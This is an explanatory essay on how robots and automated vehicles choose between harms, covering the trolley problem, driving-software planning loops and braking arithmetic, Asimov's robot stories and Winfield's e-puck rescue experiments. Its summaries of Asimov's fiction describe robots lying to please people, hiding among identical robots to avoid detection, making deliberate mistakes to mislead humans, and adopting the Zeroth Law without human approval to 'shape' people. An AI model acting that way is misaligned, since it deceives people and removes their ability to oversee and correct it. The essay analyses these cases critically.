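# Robots that must choose between harms: accident avoidance in science fiction and in real machines

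## What it means for a machine to choose between harms

A harm dilemma is a situation in which every available action will probably hurt someone. The German jurist Josef Kohler described one in 1915 under the title *Autolenker-Fall*, the case of the car driver. A motorist can still steer but is too close to stop in time. People are straight ahead, to his left and to his right, and none can get out of the way, so he will kill someone whichever way he goes. Kohler asked whether a court may punish him for killing the person he steered into, when holding his course would have killed someone else. Kohler's answer, given in Kirchmair's *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (2023), was "certainly not".

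Long before an accident, someone has to decide how a robot or automated vehicle will choose between harms, without knowing who will be involved. Science fiction writers built plots on this problem before such machines existed, and engineers, legislators and crash investigators now deal with it in vehicles on public roads.

Kohler's reply is of limited help to them because he was asking about one man after the event. A court that declines to punish a driver has decided only that he is not to blame, not that drivers ought to steer that way, still less that a manufacturer should build a fleet of cars that do. Kirchmair also points out that a split-second reflex is hardly comparable with a considered decision, and that people have so far had to accept the outcome of such accidents as a kind of fate. A programmer has no such excuse, because automated driving, as von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) observes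 in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, makes it possible for the first time to regulate the course of an unavoidable accident in advance. A fleet also covers so many kilometres that even a far-fetched combination of events becomes more likely to happen somewhere.

The programmer needs a specification, a statement of what a machine must do that is exact enough to build and test against. An instruction like "take care", which a person can follow, is useless for software. Kirchmair thinks a law governing such cars would have to contain numbers.

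### The trolley problem

In philosophy, Foot (1967) imagined a similar scene in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where one man is working. Most people agree that he should steer towards the one man. But they are appalled at a judge who frames and executes an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages, although the numbers are the same. Foot explained the difference by arguing that the negative duty not to injure others is generally stricter than the positive duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone on either track, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would be injuring one person to help others.

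Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander instead of the driver, who has fainted. If the bystander does nothing, he lets five people die but kills nobody; if he throws a switch to send the trolley onto the side track, he kills one. Thomson thought that he may still throw it. If so, killing one is not always worse than letting five die, and something else has to explain why a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor and use his organs to save five patients. Strictly speaking, the trolley problem is this puzzle about why similar cases get different verdicts, but in discussions of machines the name usually just means the scenario in which a runaway vehicle will kill several people unless someone turns it towards fewer.

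The distinction between doing harm and allowing it is easy to confuse with the distinction between acting and keeping still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* uses Foot's example of an actor who does something to a performance by doing nothing, because he spoils it by not turning up. Thomson similarly remarked that if the tram driver just sits there, he still drives his tram into the five men and kills them. "Do nothing" is therefore not a neutral setting for a moving vehicle. A moving car whose software issues no new command seems to be in the driver's position rather than the bystander's, and whoever wrote the software chose the straight path as much as any swerve. A robot that stands by while a person walks into danger is closer to the bystander.

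That doesn't settle which way the car should go. The person on the pavement was in no danger until the car turned towards him, and many people think this matters a good deal. A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a German collection on automated driving, calls it reasonable to think killing worse than letting die, especially in the eyes of the law. Thomson herself changed her mind in 2008. She argued that few bystanders would turn the trolley onto themselves if they could, and that someone unwilling to sacrifice himself should not sacrifice a stranger. William FitzPatrick replied that morality cannot demand such extreme self-sacrifice, and that the reasons for limiting the number of deaths remain. Moral philosophers have no agreed answer to give a designer, and there is a separate dispute over whether trolley cases have any bearing on cars at all.

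These stories also differ from real driving in that the outcome of each option is fixed in advance. Foot remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be certain that the man on the side track would die, since he might find a foothold on the tunnel wall and cling on. Lillehammer, in *The Trolley Problem*, a collection of essays that shares its title with Thomson's paper, reports the legal scholar Barbara Fried's complaint that moral philosophy relies too heavily on examples with fixed outcomes. In the same collection, Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless try to address this by treating the imposition of a risk as a harm in itself, one that innocent people have some claim against even if no injury follows.

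### The loop from sensing to acting

An automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human driver) runs a loop many times a second, and each pass produces a path for the next few seconds. It would therefore handle a scene like Kohler's as a series of choices rather than a single one. Other mobile robots run versions of the same loop.

The first step is sensing, in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw readings. *AROLA* (2026), a software design for scaled-down racing cars, separates this step from perception, which interprets the readings. On a street, perception has to detect an object, classify it as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a plastic bag, and track it from one picture to the next. Prediction then estimates where each object will go. *STCLocker* (2025) describes how driving software such as Apollo and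 Autoware has a separate module for this. In the simulations of *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026), the lidar delivered a new picture every 0.1 seconds and the software looked 5.4 seconds ahead, in 18 steps of 0.3 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 75 metres in 5.4 seconds.

Next, software called the trajectory planner generates possible paths, scores them and picks one. According to *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Autoware's planner looks for the path and speed that keep both collision risk and deviation from the intended course low, within the vehicle's physical limits. Emergency manoeuvres require more calculation. The system in *Dodging the Moose* (2026), a study of automated swerving in a real vehicle, also computes the time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if nobody changes speed or direction, and an index of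 how extreme the steering would have to be. One of its planners searches for the best manoeuvre, and another imitates a person who turns the wheel as far as it will go. A controller then converts the chosen path into steering and braking, and the loop repeats.

Speed matters here almost as much as accuracy. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machines that act in the physical world, notes that a rough estimate of the present situation can be more useful than an accurate estimate of an old one, and that a planner that takes two seconds may be too slow for avoiding collisions. In two seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres. The loop in *Beyond Planning* (2026) runs 20 times a second, so each pass has 50 milliseconds, of which perception takes about 16. When the car perceived its surroundings only five times a second and held its last command in between, its driving performance collapsed.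 A fast correction between these updates largely prevented this.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on the sensors of automated vehicles, points out that each module in the loop relies on the one before it, so a mistake in perception can lead to a wrong prediction and then to needless braking or a crash. One remedy is for each step to pass on how uncertain its result is. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) reports a test of this in 100 simulated trials. A planner that ignored uncertainty collided in 36% of them, while one that received it from every earlier step collided in none. The second planner's true collision rate could still be up to about 3%, but the gap between the two is too wide to be due to chance.

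Somebody has to fix something at every step.

| Step | What a specification has to fix |
|---|---|
| Sense | At what distance, and in what light and weather, the sensors must pick up a person; how old a reading may be |
| Classify | Which categories exist; how sure the software must be before it treats a shape as a person; what happens to an object that fits no category |
| Predict | How many seconds to look ahead; which movements count as possible, including unlawful ones such as crossing against a red light |
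| Generate options | Which manoeuvres the planner may consider: braking only, changing lane, leaving the road |
| Score | What counts as harm; how probability and severity combine; whose harm carries what weight |
| Act | How hard the machine may brake or steer, and how many false alarms (emergency reactions to a hazard that is not there) are tolerable |
| Repeat | The time limit for each pass; whether a new picture may overturn a manoeuvre that has already begun |

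The scoring step looks most like Kohler's question. A common way to score a path is by its risk, the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm expected from it. Suppose that braking in a straight line carries a 60% chance of hitting a pedestrian slowly, and that swerving carries a 10% chance of hitting a cyclist hard. If the designer rates the harm of the slow impact at 0.1 and the hard one at 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, braking scores 0.06 and swerving 0.08, so the car brakes. If the designer rates the slow impact at 0.2 instead, braking scores 0.12 and the car swerves at the cyclist. The car's choice can therefore depend on a harm rating that its sensors can't supply.

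But the other rows can determine the outcome before any scoring takes place. If the planner is only allowed to brake, it never compares the pedestrian with the cyclist, and it will not swerve into the cyclist even though no code refers to him. If the classifier mistakes the pedestrian for a plastic bag, the harm scale makes no difference, however carefully it was designed.

### A braking example

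How fast the car was going also decides a great deal. Take a car with a delay of 0.1 seconds between the moment a person comes into view and the moment the brakes take hold, and a deceleration of 8 m/s² from then on, which is hard braking on a dry road. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the stopping distance is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) the car rolls a little under 1.4 metres during the delay and a little over 12 metres under braking, about 13.4 metres in all. If a person steps out 8 metres ahead, the car cannot stop in time. Its speed when it has covered the distance *s* to the person is

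√(*v*² − 2*a*(*s* − *vt*))

which comes to about 34 km/h. From 40 km/h, the same formula gives an impact at about 13 km/h. From 36 km/h there is no impact, because the car stops after 7.25 metres. The limit lies at about 38 km/h. Driving 10 km/h slower thus takes some 21 km/h off the impact, since braking distance grows with the square of speed and a braking car sheds much of its speed in the last few metres.

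Suppose there is also a cyclist beside the car. At 50 km/h, the car can miss the pedestrian only by steering into the cyclist, which puts it in Kohler's position. At 36 km/h, there is no dilemma, because the car can brake and stop in time. The difference comes from the speed the car chose a few seconds earlier, perhaps next to a row of parked vans, when nobody was yet in danger. Even at 50 km/h, braking removes more than half of the car's kinetic energy before the impact. Engineers call this collision mitigation, which means making an unavoidable collision less severe.

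The safety margin is small, though. If the lidar in the simulations above misses the pedestrian in one picture, the delay grows by 0.1 seconds, and the car that was doing 36 km/h hits the pedestrian at about 7 km/h. With the original delay but on a wet road, where the deceleration is 5 m/s², it would hit at about 20 km/h. A car that had to rule out every such collision would crawl past every parked van in the rain, and few people would want to ride in it. Designers who choose a lower speed therefore still have to compare harms, but they do so earlier and under less pressure, weighing many small risks against everybody's travel time.

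### Five questions

Five questions show how much of the choice between harms anyone has specified, whether the machine is a character in a story or a real car.

- What counts as harm? Death is the easy entry. Injury, fright, damage to property and the mere imposition of a risk may or may not be on the list.
- What does the machine know? The trolley driver knows that there are five men on one track and one on the other. A car has a shape that is probably a person and a guess at where it will be in two seconds.
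- How does it compare harms? It may count heads, multiply probability by severity, rank some people above others, or make no comparison at all.
- What does it do by default, when the rules run out or the software cannot decide? For vehicles the usual answer is a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot or should not go on driving. A stop is not harmless everywhere.
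- Who decided? It could be a legislator, a company, a single programmer with a deadline, or nobody. Kirchmair wants the law to decide, because he does not think that manufacturers or private individuals are entitled to settle matters of life and death in advance. The contribution to *Autonomes Fahren* asks less: that the industry debate and explain, before anyone is hurt, its reasoning behind the algorithms that could kill.

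## Asimov's robots and the rule against harm

The best-known rules for how a machine should treat people come from science fiction. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a two-part article for computing professionals, traces them to 1940, when the American writer Isaac Asimov worked them out with the editor John W. Campbell. They first appeared in print in Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), a short story in which two engineers recite them to each other:

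- First Law: a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm.
- Second Law: a robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
- Third Law: a robot must preserve itself, unless doing so would break either of the other two laws.

In the stories, the manufacturer builds the laws into each robot's "positronic" brain, so a robot can't choose to ignore them. A reader can therefore treat the laws as a specification and each story as a test of it.

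Foot ranked the duty not to injure people above the duty to help them, but the First Law ranks the two equally. A robot that must choose between harms therefore breaks the law whatever it does. Kohler's motorist would break it whether he steered left, steered right or held his course. The law also includes no measure of harm that would let him choose the least bad of the three.

In "Robbie", Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor without slowing down and knocks the breath out of her. Strictly speaking, he has injured her. Clarke infers that Robbie judged a moment's breathlessness less harmful than a collision with the tractor. He concludes that a robot is useful only if it can judge how far to breach Asimov's laws.

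### An order against self-preservation

"Runaround" takes place on Mercury, where the engineers Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan need selenium to repair the photocell banks that protect them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later, Speedy hasn't returned, and in the two hours Donovan has tracked its position, it has circled the pool four times. The men eventually work out that Speedy is circling because volcanic gas seeping out near the pool contains carbon monoxide, which corrodes iron, the robot's main material. The Third Law drives Speedy away from the gas, while the Second Law drives it towards the selenium.

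In Asimov's account, each law sets up a "potential" in the positronic brain, a push of a certain strength, and the robot follows the stronger push. By the wording of the laws alone, Speedy should have walked into the gas, because the Second Law outranks the Third. But the manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in Speedy's model because the robot was so expensive, and Donovan had given his order casually, so the two pushes were equal at a certain distance from the pool.

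A little algebra shows why Speedy could not get away. Suppose that the order pulls the robot towards the pool with a constant strength *O*, and that the danger pushes it back with a strength *D*/*r*, where *r* is the distance from the pool. The two balance at

*r* = *D*/*O*

Speedy approaches when it is further out, where the order is stronger, and retreats when it is closer in, where the danger is stronger. The balance is stable, so Speedy returns to it after a small disturbance.

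The engineers' first remedy fails for this reason. They have two old robots throw jars of oxalic acid behind Speedy, where the heat breaks the acid down and releases more carbon monoxide. Speedy runs from the new gas towards the men, then drifts back to its old circle as the gas disperses. The gas raises *D* briefly, which moves the point of balance but does not remove it. A much more urgent order would raise *O* and shrink the circle until Speedy reached the selenium, but Speedy is too confused to take further orders.

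Powell decides that they have to get "outside both rules". He walks out into the sunlight, where his suit will protect him for only about twenty minutes, and calls for help. The First Law now overrides everything else. One of the old robots comes to rescue him even though he orders it to stay away, and then Speedy recovers and carries him into the shade. Donovan then sends Speedy to a different pool with orders to get the selenium no matter what, and the robot returns in 42 minutes.

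The men would have died within days without the selenium, so human lives were at stake from the beginning. But Donovan had told Speedy only that they needed some and where to find it. A robot can only act on the harm it knows about. Clarke cites a story in which a person tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another robot to serve it. The milk poisons someone, though neither robot knows it is doing harm. A character in *The Naked Sun* (1957) complains that roboticists have left the crucial words "to its knowledge" out of the First Law.

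### Hurt feelings

Asimov's "Liar!" (1941) is about Herbie, a robot that can read minds because of an unknown fault in its manufacture. The story was reprinted in *I, Robot* (1950), a collection of his early robot stories. Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, is secretly in love with a colleague, and Herbie tells her that the colleague loves her too. It also tells the mathematician Peter Bogert that the director, Lanning, has resigned and that Bogert will succeed him. Both statements are false, and Calvin learns from the colleague himself that he is about to marry someone else.

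Calvin asks Bogert what kind of harm the First Law covers, and he says any kind. If so, it must include hurt feelings and disappointed hopes. An ordinary robot would know little about these, but Herbie can see in advance which answer will hurt, so it tells people what they want to hear.

Herbie had far more information about the people around it than any car will have about pedestrians, but it still did harm because it considered only how each answer would feel at the time. Its lie spared Calvin the disappointment of the truth but humiliated her later. A specification that counts hurt feelings as harm must also define how far ahead the robot has to consider consequences, which the First Law does not do.

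The same rule soon leaves Herbie with no acceptable answer. Lanning and Bogert want to know what went wrong during its manufacture, and it knows. Telling them would hurt their pride, because a machine would have solved a problem that they could not, but refusing would also hurt them, because they want the answer. Lanning suggests that the two men leave and that Herbie tell only Calvin, but they would still know where the solution came from. Calvin takes revenge on Herbie by repeating both halves of the dilemma until it collapses, permanently insane.

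A person in Herbie's place could have said nothing, or decided that an important answer justified a little wounded pride. Herbie can do neither, because the First Law also forbids harm through inaction and gives him no way to weigh one hurt against the other. Clarke points out that a robot could get stuck in the same way if two people were in equal danger and it could save only one. A laboratory in Bristol later staged this situation with small robots.

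### Removing the inaction clause

In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), from the same collection, the inaction clause has made robots too protective. Physicists at a research base in space sometimes have to work in weak gamma radiation, which is harmless for half an hour, but whenever one does, the nearest robot rushes in to drag him out. If the radiation is slightly stronger, it destroys the robot's brain before the robot reaches him. The physicists explain that there is no danger, but the robots reply that a man might forget the time and stay for an hour. The robots also disregard orders to keep out, because the First Law outranks the Second. The First Law sets no minimum level of risk, so even a very small chance of harm makes a robot intervene.

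The manufacturer therefore builds a few robots for the base with only half of the First Law, which says that no robot may harm a human being. Calvin explains to Bogert what such a robot could do. It could drop a heavy weight above a person without breaking the law, because it would know that it was strong and fast enough to catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the robot could decide not to catch it, since gravity, not the robot's action, would then cause the harm. The person would die even though the robot had obeyed the shortened law at every step.

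Most people would call this killing, as Thomson did in the case of the idle tram driver. The shortened law fails because it applies to each moment separately. To close the loophole, a designer would have to make the robot responsible for dangers it created earlier. The same problem arises with a car that accelerates towards a crossing, relying on its brakes. The car has hurt nobody yet, but it has made someone's safety depend on what it does next.

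Calvin also uses a falling weight to try to find out which of sixty-three robots lacks the inaction clause. An exasperated physicist has told one of the modified robots to "go lose yourself", and it has hidden among sixty-two ordinary robots of the same model. In the test, a weight drops towards a man in a chair, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment. The First Law compels the ordinary robots to dash forward, even after they have seen that he is safe, but the modified robot is free to stay where it is. In ten trials all sixty-three dash forward, because the modified robot copies the others to avoid discovery.

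For the second version, Calvin puts high-voltage cables between the robots and the man and warns the robots that touching the cables will kill them. She expects the First Law to send the ordinary robots forward anyway and self-preservation to keep the modified one in its seat. This time none of them moves. Clarke explains that Asimov treats the First Law as no longer applying when a robot knows it cannot prevent the harm, so the Third Law keeps the robot from destroying itself needlessly. A robot that expected to die on the cables could not expect to reach the man. Clarke adds that this solution comes from the robot's presumed skill at analysing its situation and not from the laws themselves.

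Neither experiment distinguishes between robots with different rules, because the rules lead to the same behaviour in both tests. An engineer who watched only the first test might have certified all sixty-three robots as safe.

### Comparing harms and breaking ties

Asimov fixed much of this in *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), a novel about more sophisticated robots. In passages that Clarke quotes, a robot compares the amounts of harm, or "misery", that its options would cause. If two options are precisely equal, the robot avoids freezing by picking one "in a completely unpredictable way" and then following that choice without questioning it.

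In the novel, these robots usually give more weight to harm done by acting than to harm done by failing to act, if other things are roughly equal. This brings the First Law closer to Foot's view. They should also prefer truth to falsehood when the harm is about the same either way. If Herbie had worked like this, it could have settled its last dilemma with the equivalent of a coin toss. Robots in the novel can still seize up when two orders contradict each other, a condition called "roblock". Asimov's text treats it as a mathematical truth that some contradiction can stop any brain, however subtle.

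The instruction to stick to the choice probably matters more than the coin toss. Exact ties are rare when a machine estimates quantities from imperfect sensors, but near ties are common, and which option is slightly better can change from moment to moment. A robot might be halfway between two people who are walking towards separate holes, and set off towards the first. A second later, the other person is nearer the edge and further from help, so the robot turns round. If it makes a fresh decision at every step, it may go back and forth in the middle until both people have fallen in.

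A robot that sticks to its first choice can save one of the people heading toward the hole, but it will keep going even if that person notices the hole and stops. The designer of an automated vehicle faces the same trade-off when deciding whether new sensor readings may override a swerve that has already begun.

Clarke mentions that a robot can also break a deadlock by making a small arbitrary change, such as moving a short distance in any direction, and then evaluating its situation again. This works if the change makes one option clearly better. It would not have helped Speedy, because the two pushes would have returned it to the circle, much as they did after the oxalic acid.

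None of these methods includes a way to measure misery. Clarke asks how a robot should compare a high probability of slight harm to one person with a low probability of serious harm to another. He finds that Asimov's stories are inconsistent on this and do not always fit the wording of the First Law. The stories also differ on whose harm counts. In "Evidence" (1946), a robot may not judge whether anyone deserves to die and must not harm any human being, good or bad. In *The Naked Sun*, a robot tells a man that it must protect him ahead of someone else. In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), robots decide by the number of people, because judging people's talent or usefulness would take so long that the robots could not act. This supports counting people as a way to save time, but does not establish that it is the right way to value lives.

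### From a human being to humanity

If a robot may harm one person to save several, it may eventually have to consider everybody. Clarke finds an early version of this idea in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which huge computers called Machines manage the world's economy. A Machine may harm a human being only minimally, and only to save a greater number. The Machines also make deliberate mistakes so that people will keep believing that the Machines are fallible and that humans still have a role.

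In *Robots and Empire* (1985), a robot facing a threat to humanity formulates the Zeroth Law: a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. The First Law no longer applies when obeying it would violate the Zeroth Law, so a robot may kill a person if it concludes that humanity's survival depends on it.

No human approved this change. The robots in the novel notice that roboticists can already alter the laws' effect by redefining "human being", and they begin to wonder whether robots might modify the laws too. The robot that first raises the possibility freezes before finishing the sentence.

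A human roboticist objects that humanity is an abstraction, so an injury to it can't be seen the way an injury to a particular person can. The robot replies that it can sense the hum of mental activity from the Earth's population and can imagine a similar hum from the whole Galaxy. That answer is of little use to a machine without telepathy. Clarke adds that "humanity" may mean all individual people taken together, or something over and above them, as "the State" can. Asimov uses both meanings. A robot using the first could try to add up the harm to individuals, while one using the second might decide that humanity was flourishing even though a great many people were suffering.

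One of Asimov's robots remarks that the First Law deals with individuals and certainties, while the Zeroth Law deals with vague groups and probabilities. Clarke thinks this contrast is exaggerated, since harm to individuals is also uncertain, but he agrees that the probability of harm is far harder to estimate for groups.

With eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-billion increase in the chance that everyone will die amounts to eight expected deaths, which would outweigh the certain death of one person. Nobody can estimate the probability of such a catastrophe to nine decimal places, so a robot that reasoned this way could kill someone because of a tiny error in its estimate. It would also have little chance to learn from its mistakes. Robbie can see afterwards whether the girl is breathing, but a robot that has killed someone to prevent a catastrophe can't observe whether the catastrophe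 would have happened otherwise.

Clarke also worried about who would be in charge. The robots adopt the Zeroth Law because they think they judge humanity's interests better than anyone else, and they eventually decide that they must "shape" people as well as choose between them. He expected robots under the revised laws to treat humans more paternalistically than robots under the original three would.

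### What engineers made of the laws

Clarke read the stories as a thought experiment about a design and tried to work out which other rules Asimov's robots must be following. He found that they needed one rule against acting unless the laws governed their actions, another requiring them to carry out their programmed duties, and a third against helping to build robots exempt from the laws. They also needed rules for robots that supervised other robots. He thought that even this longer list would not guarantee good behaviour, and that the extra rules would create new conflicts. He also doubted that people could agree on a real version, because the political process would probably produce "fuzzy generalities" rather than a specification anyone could program.

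Clarke concluded that the stories disprove the idea Asimov began with, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories don't fully support that conclusion. Asimov chose circumstances in which something would go wrong, so his plots can reveal gaps in the wording of the laws, but not how often a rule would fail in practice or whether a better one exists. Clarke makes a stronger case that the laws depend on definitions they don't contain. For example, if a designer tells a robot to recognise humans by their accent, it can obey the First Law and still harm anyone who speaks differently.

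The engineers Murphy and Woods (2009), in *Beyond Asimov*, raised more practical objections. Armies were already putting weapons on robots, and robots could not reliably recognise people or understand what was happening around them. Some of their technical complaints are now out of date, such as the remark that machines could not yet hold open-ended conversations. Their main objection, that the First Law makes the robot responsible for safety, has held up better. In law, a robot is a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, gave it the wrong instructions or failed to stop it in time.

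Murphy and Woods use the term functional morality for the assumption that a robot can make moral decisions itself. Operational morality connects what the robot does with the decisions of the people who design, sell and use it. As an example of poor practice, they point out that many robots had no reliable procedure for returning home or stopping when they lost the radio signal, even though engineers know radio links fail. They also mention a Carnegie Mellon University team that set out in 1995 to drive autonomously from Pittsburgh to Los Angeles without all the necessary permits and had to stop in Kansas.

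They propose three laws of their own:

- People may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it, taken as one system, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
- A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles.
- A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided that it can hand over control smoothly and still comply with the other two laws.

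In practice, this would mean formal safety plans, checklists and a recorder on every robot so that investigators can learn what it was doing before an accident. Such measures would have helped in several of Asimov's stories. For instance, testing Speedy near volcanic gas might have exposed the strengthened Third Law before anyone's life depended on it.

But Kohler's motorist could not use the new first law to decide which way to steer. It requires a manufacturer to meet the highest standards, and somebody still has to write a standard for harm dilemmas. The second law also requires considerable judgement from the robot, which has to recognise people's roles and work out what each role calls for. IEEE Intelligent Systems' *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) treats both sets of laws as assuming that robots can make moral decisions, an assumption Murphy and Woods had criticised in Asimov's laws.

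Their article also annoyed some of Asimov's admirers. In *Beyond Asimov; The Three Laws of Responsible Robotics* (2009), a post for her rescue robotics centre, CRASAR, Murphy reported that the hate mail had already started. An obvious defence of Asimov is that he needed the laws to fail in interesting ways. He said that they contained "just enough ambiguity" for new stories, and that he could always find another angle in their 61 words. Murphy and Woods accept this and call the laws a "clever literary device". According to the Ohio State University press release *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009), Woods also believes that Asimov never meant engineers to follow the laws to the letter.

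Clarke admits that his analysis may seem unfair to a writer of fiction, but argues that the laws influence people who design real robots, if only subconsciously. Murphy likewise challenged the laws because people were treating them as a serious framework for relations between humans and robots. After the film *I, Robot* came out, the Singularity Institute organised an event and a website called "Three Laws Unsafe" to correct public expectations of robots. Gaps in the laws are excusable in fiction, but an engineer who copies their wording into a real specification also copies the gaps.

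## The Bristol robot that had to choose whom to save

The roboticist Alan Winfield believed until 2014 that nobody could build a robot that chose its actions by ethical rules. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, says he changed his mind while thinking about a pedestrian who is about to walk into a hole in the pavement. A passer-by can intervene only if he can predict where the pedestrian is going and what intervening would achieve. Engineers already made such predictions with simulators, which they routinely used to test robot programs before running them on real machines. Winfield's idea was to let the robot use a simulator while it was moving.

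Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested this with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One, named A after Asimov, had to cross an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres to reach a goal. Another, named H, stood in for a human. A hole 60 centimetres square, which existed only in software, lay between them and the far side. A received the hole's position as data, but H could not detect it. H drove straight ahead unless its infrared sensors detected something close by, which made it steer away. A could therefore save H by getting in its way.

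### The selection rule

Every half second, an overhead tracking system sent the robots' positions and headings to a simulator on a laptop. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each cycle it could simulate about 30 possible actions for A, each 10 seconds into the future. It assumed that H would continue straight at the same speed. At the next cycle, it discarded its predictions and started again from the robots' new positions. This corrected the small errors that built up because H never drove perfectly straight, but it also meant that nothing carried over from one decision to the next.

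The software scored each predicted outcome for danger. In an example with four possible actions, Winfield and colleagues give a safe outcome 0, a low-speed collision 4 and a fall into the hole 10.

| A's action | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the selection rule, the robot acts normally and protects itself if the human is equally safe whatever it does. Otherwise it takes the action that is least unsafe for the human. In this example, robot A moves ahead and to the right, risking a collision, because every other action lets the human fall.

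Winfield and colleagues remark that their rule closely resembles the First Law. Unlike the First Law, it ranks a bump as better than a fall, so a robot following it could knock the breath out of a girl to save her from a tractor. If the human will fall whatever the robot does, all the scores are equal and the robot goes back to its own task. Asimov's robots did much the same when they stayed in their seats behind the high-voltage cables.

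With 30 actions to score, the programmers replaced the table with a calculation. One term drew A towards its goal, and a stronger one drew it towards any robot in danger. They called these terms potential functions, which work rather like the potentials in Speedy's brain.

### Three trials

In the first trial, A was alone. The direct route to its goal led through the hole, and A went round the hole every time. In the second trial, H drove towards the hole. Every time, A left its route, headed H off and then continued to its goal.

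Winfield (2014) writes in a blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, that the team then felt a paper needed more than "we built it and it works just fine". They added a second stand-in, H2, which started at the same distance from the hole as H. In 33 runs, A saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Overall, it saved a third of the robots in danger (22 of 66). With so few runs, the true rate of saving neither could be from about 27% to 59%.

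Many of the successes were due to chance. The e-pucks never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the simulation sometimes predicted danger for one of them slightly earlier, and A was already on its way when the second warning came. If the first rescue was quick enough, A could save the other robot too. In a perfectly symmetrical arena, A would presumably have done worse.

### Why the robot saved neither

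In one of the failed runs, A detected danger to both robots 5.7 seconds after the start. At 7.6 seconds it had still not settled on either, and by 10.5 seconds it had missed its chance to save them. It then turned back towards its own goal, which it reached after 21.2 seconds. Unlike Asimov's Herbie, A never stopped working.

The team saw in the videos that A would set off towards one robot, detect the other almost immediately and turn round. Winfield calls this dithering, and says there was clearly time to save one of them. A decided again every half second, with no rule for ties and nothing to make it finish a rescue it had begun. It travelled at most 5 centimetres in each cycle, so setting off in one direction and coming back wasted a full second.

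An example with invented numbers shows how this happens and how to prevent it. Suppose that A could head off H at a point 30 centimetres to its left, or H2 at a point 30 centimetres to its right. It has to reach one of these points within 4 seconds. The danger scores vary slightly from cycle to cycle because the measurements are noisy. In the last column, A adds a bonus of 0.5 to the score of whichever robot it is already heading for.

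| Time | Danger to H | Danger to H2 | No bonus: target, then position | Bonus of 0.5: target, then position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 7.1 | 7.0 | H, 5 cm left | H, 5 cm left |
| 0.5 s | 7.0 | 7.2 | H2, centre | H (7.5 to 7.2), 10 cm left |
| 1.0 s | 7.3 | 7.1 | H, 5 cm left | H (7.8 to 7.1), 15 cm left |
| 1.5 s | 7.2 | 7.4 | H2, centre | H (7.7 to 7.4), 20 cm left |
| 2.0 s | 7.5 | 7.4 | H, 5 cm left | H (8.0 to 7.4), 25 cm left |
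| 2.5 s | 7.4 | 7.6 | H2, centre | H (7.9 to 7.6), 30 cm left |

With the bonus, A reaches H after 3 seconds, but without it A ends up back where it started. The decision at 1.5 seconds causes the failure, because A is then 25 centimetres from H's point and could still get there just in time. Instead it turns round, and half a second later it is too far from both.

The bonus can make the robot turn too late when the situation really changes. Suppose that H notices the hole and begins to slow down, so that the danger to H falls to 6.9 at 0.5 seconds, to 6.0 at 1.0 seconds and soon to nothing. A robot without the bonus turns towards H2 at 0.5 seconds. It has 35 centimetres to cover and arrives at 4.0 seconds, just in time. A robot with the bonus keeps heading for H at 0.5 seconds, because the bonus raises H's score to 7.4, against 7.2 for H2. It turns only at 1.0 seconds, when it is 40 centimetres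 from where it needs to be, and arrives a second too late to stop H2 from falling.

A larger bonus would delay the turn further, and a bonus of 8 would keep the robot heading for H even after the danger to H had gone. A designer therefore wants a bonus larger than the usual noise but smaller than any difference that matters. The noise can be measured in a laboratory, but which differences matter depends on how much worse one person's prospects must be before the robot should abandon another.

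### Who should break the tie

Winfield and colleagues considered adding a rule for choosing between H and H2 but decided against it. They thought that such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering, and that roboticists and ethicists would have to design ethical robots together. Winfield says they also wanted to see what the robot would do in a balanced dilemma. A reader of his blog replied with the passage from *The Robots of Dawn* in which a robot picks at random and sticks to its choice.

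The reply has some force, because the team's reason covers only half of the problem. Engineers have good grounds for not deciding alone whether a robot should save a child before an adult, since that is an ethical question. But whether the robot should finish a rescue it has begun is mostly a practical question. A bonus for the current target favours nobody in advance, because it works the same way whichever robot A approaches first. Leaving out both rules also affected the outcome. In 14 runs A saved neither robot, which was worse for one and no better for the other than saving either would have been.

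Two later simulations broke the tie, but hardly on ethical grounds. *Implementing Asimov's First Law of Robotics* (Alvarez, Berge and colleagues, 2017), a student project at the University of Bergen, simulated a robot and two humans on a grid with squares of lava. The robot went first to whoever was in greater danger. If the danger was equal, it chose the human its program had considered last, so a person's place in a list could decide who was saved.

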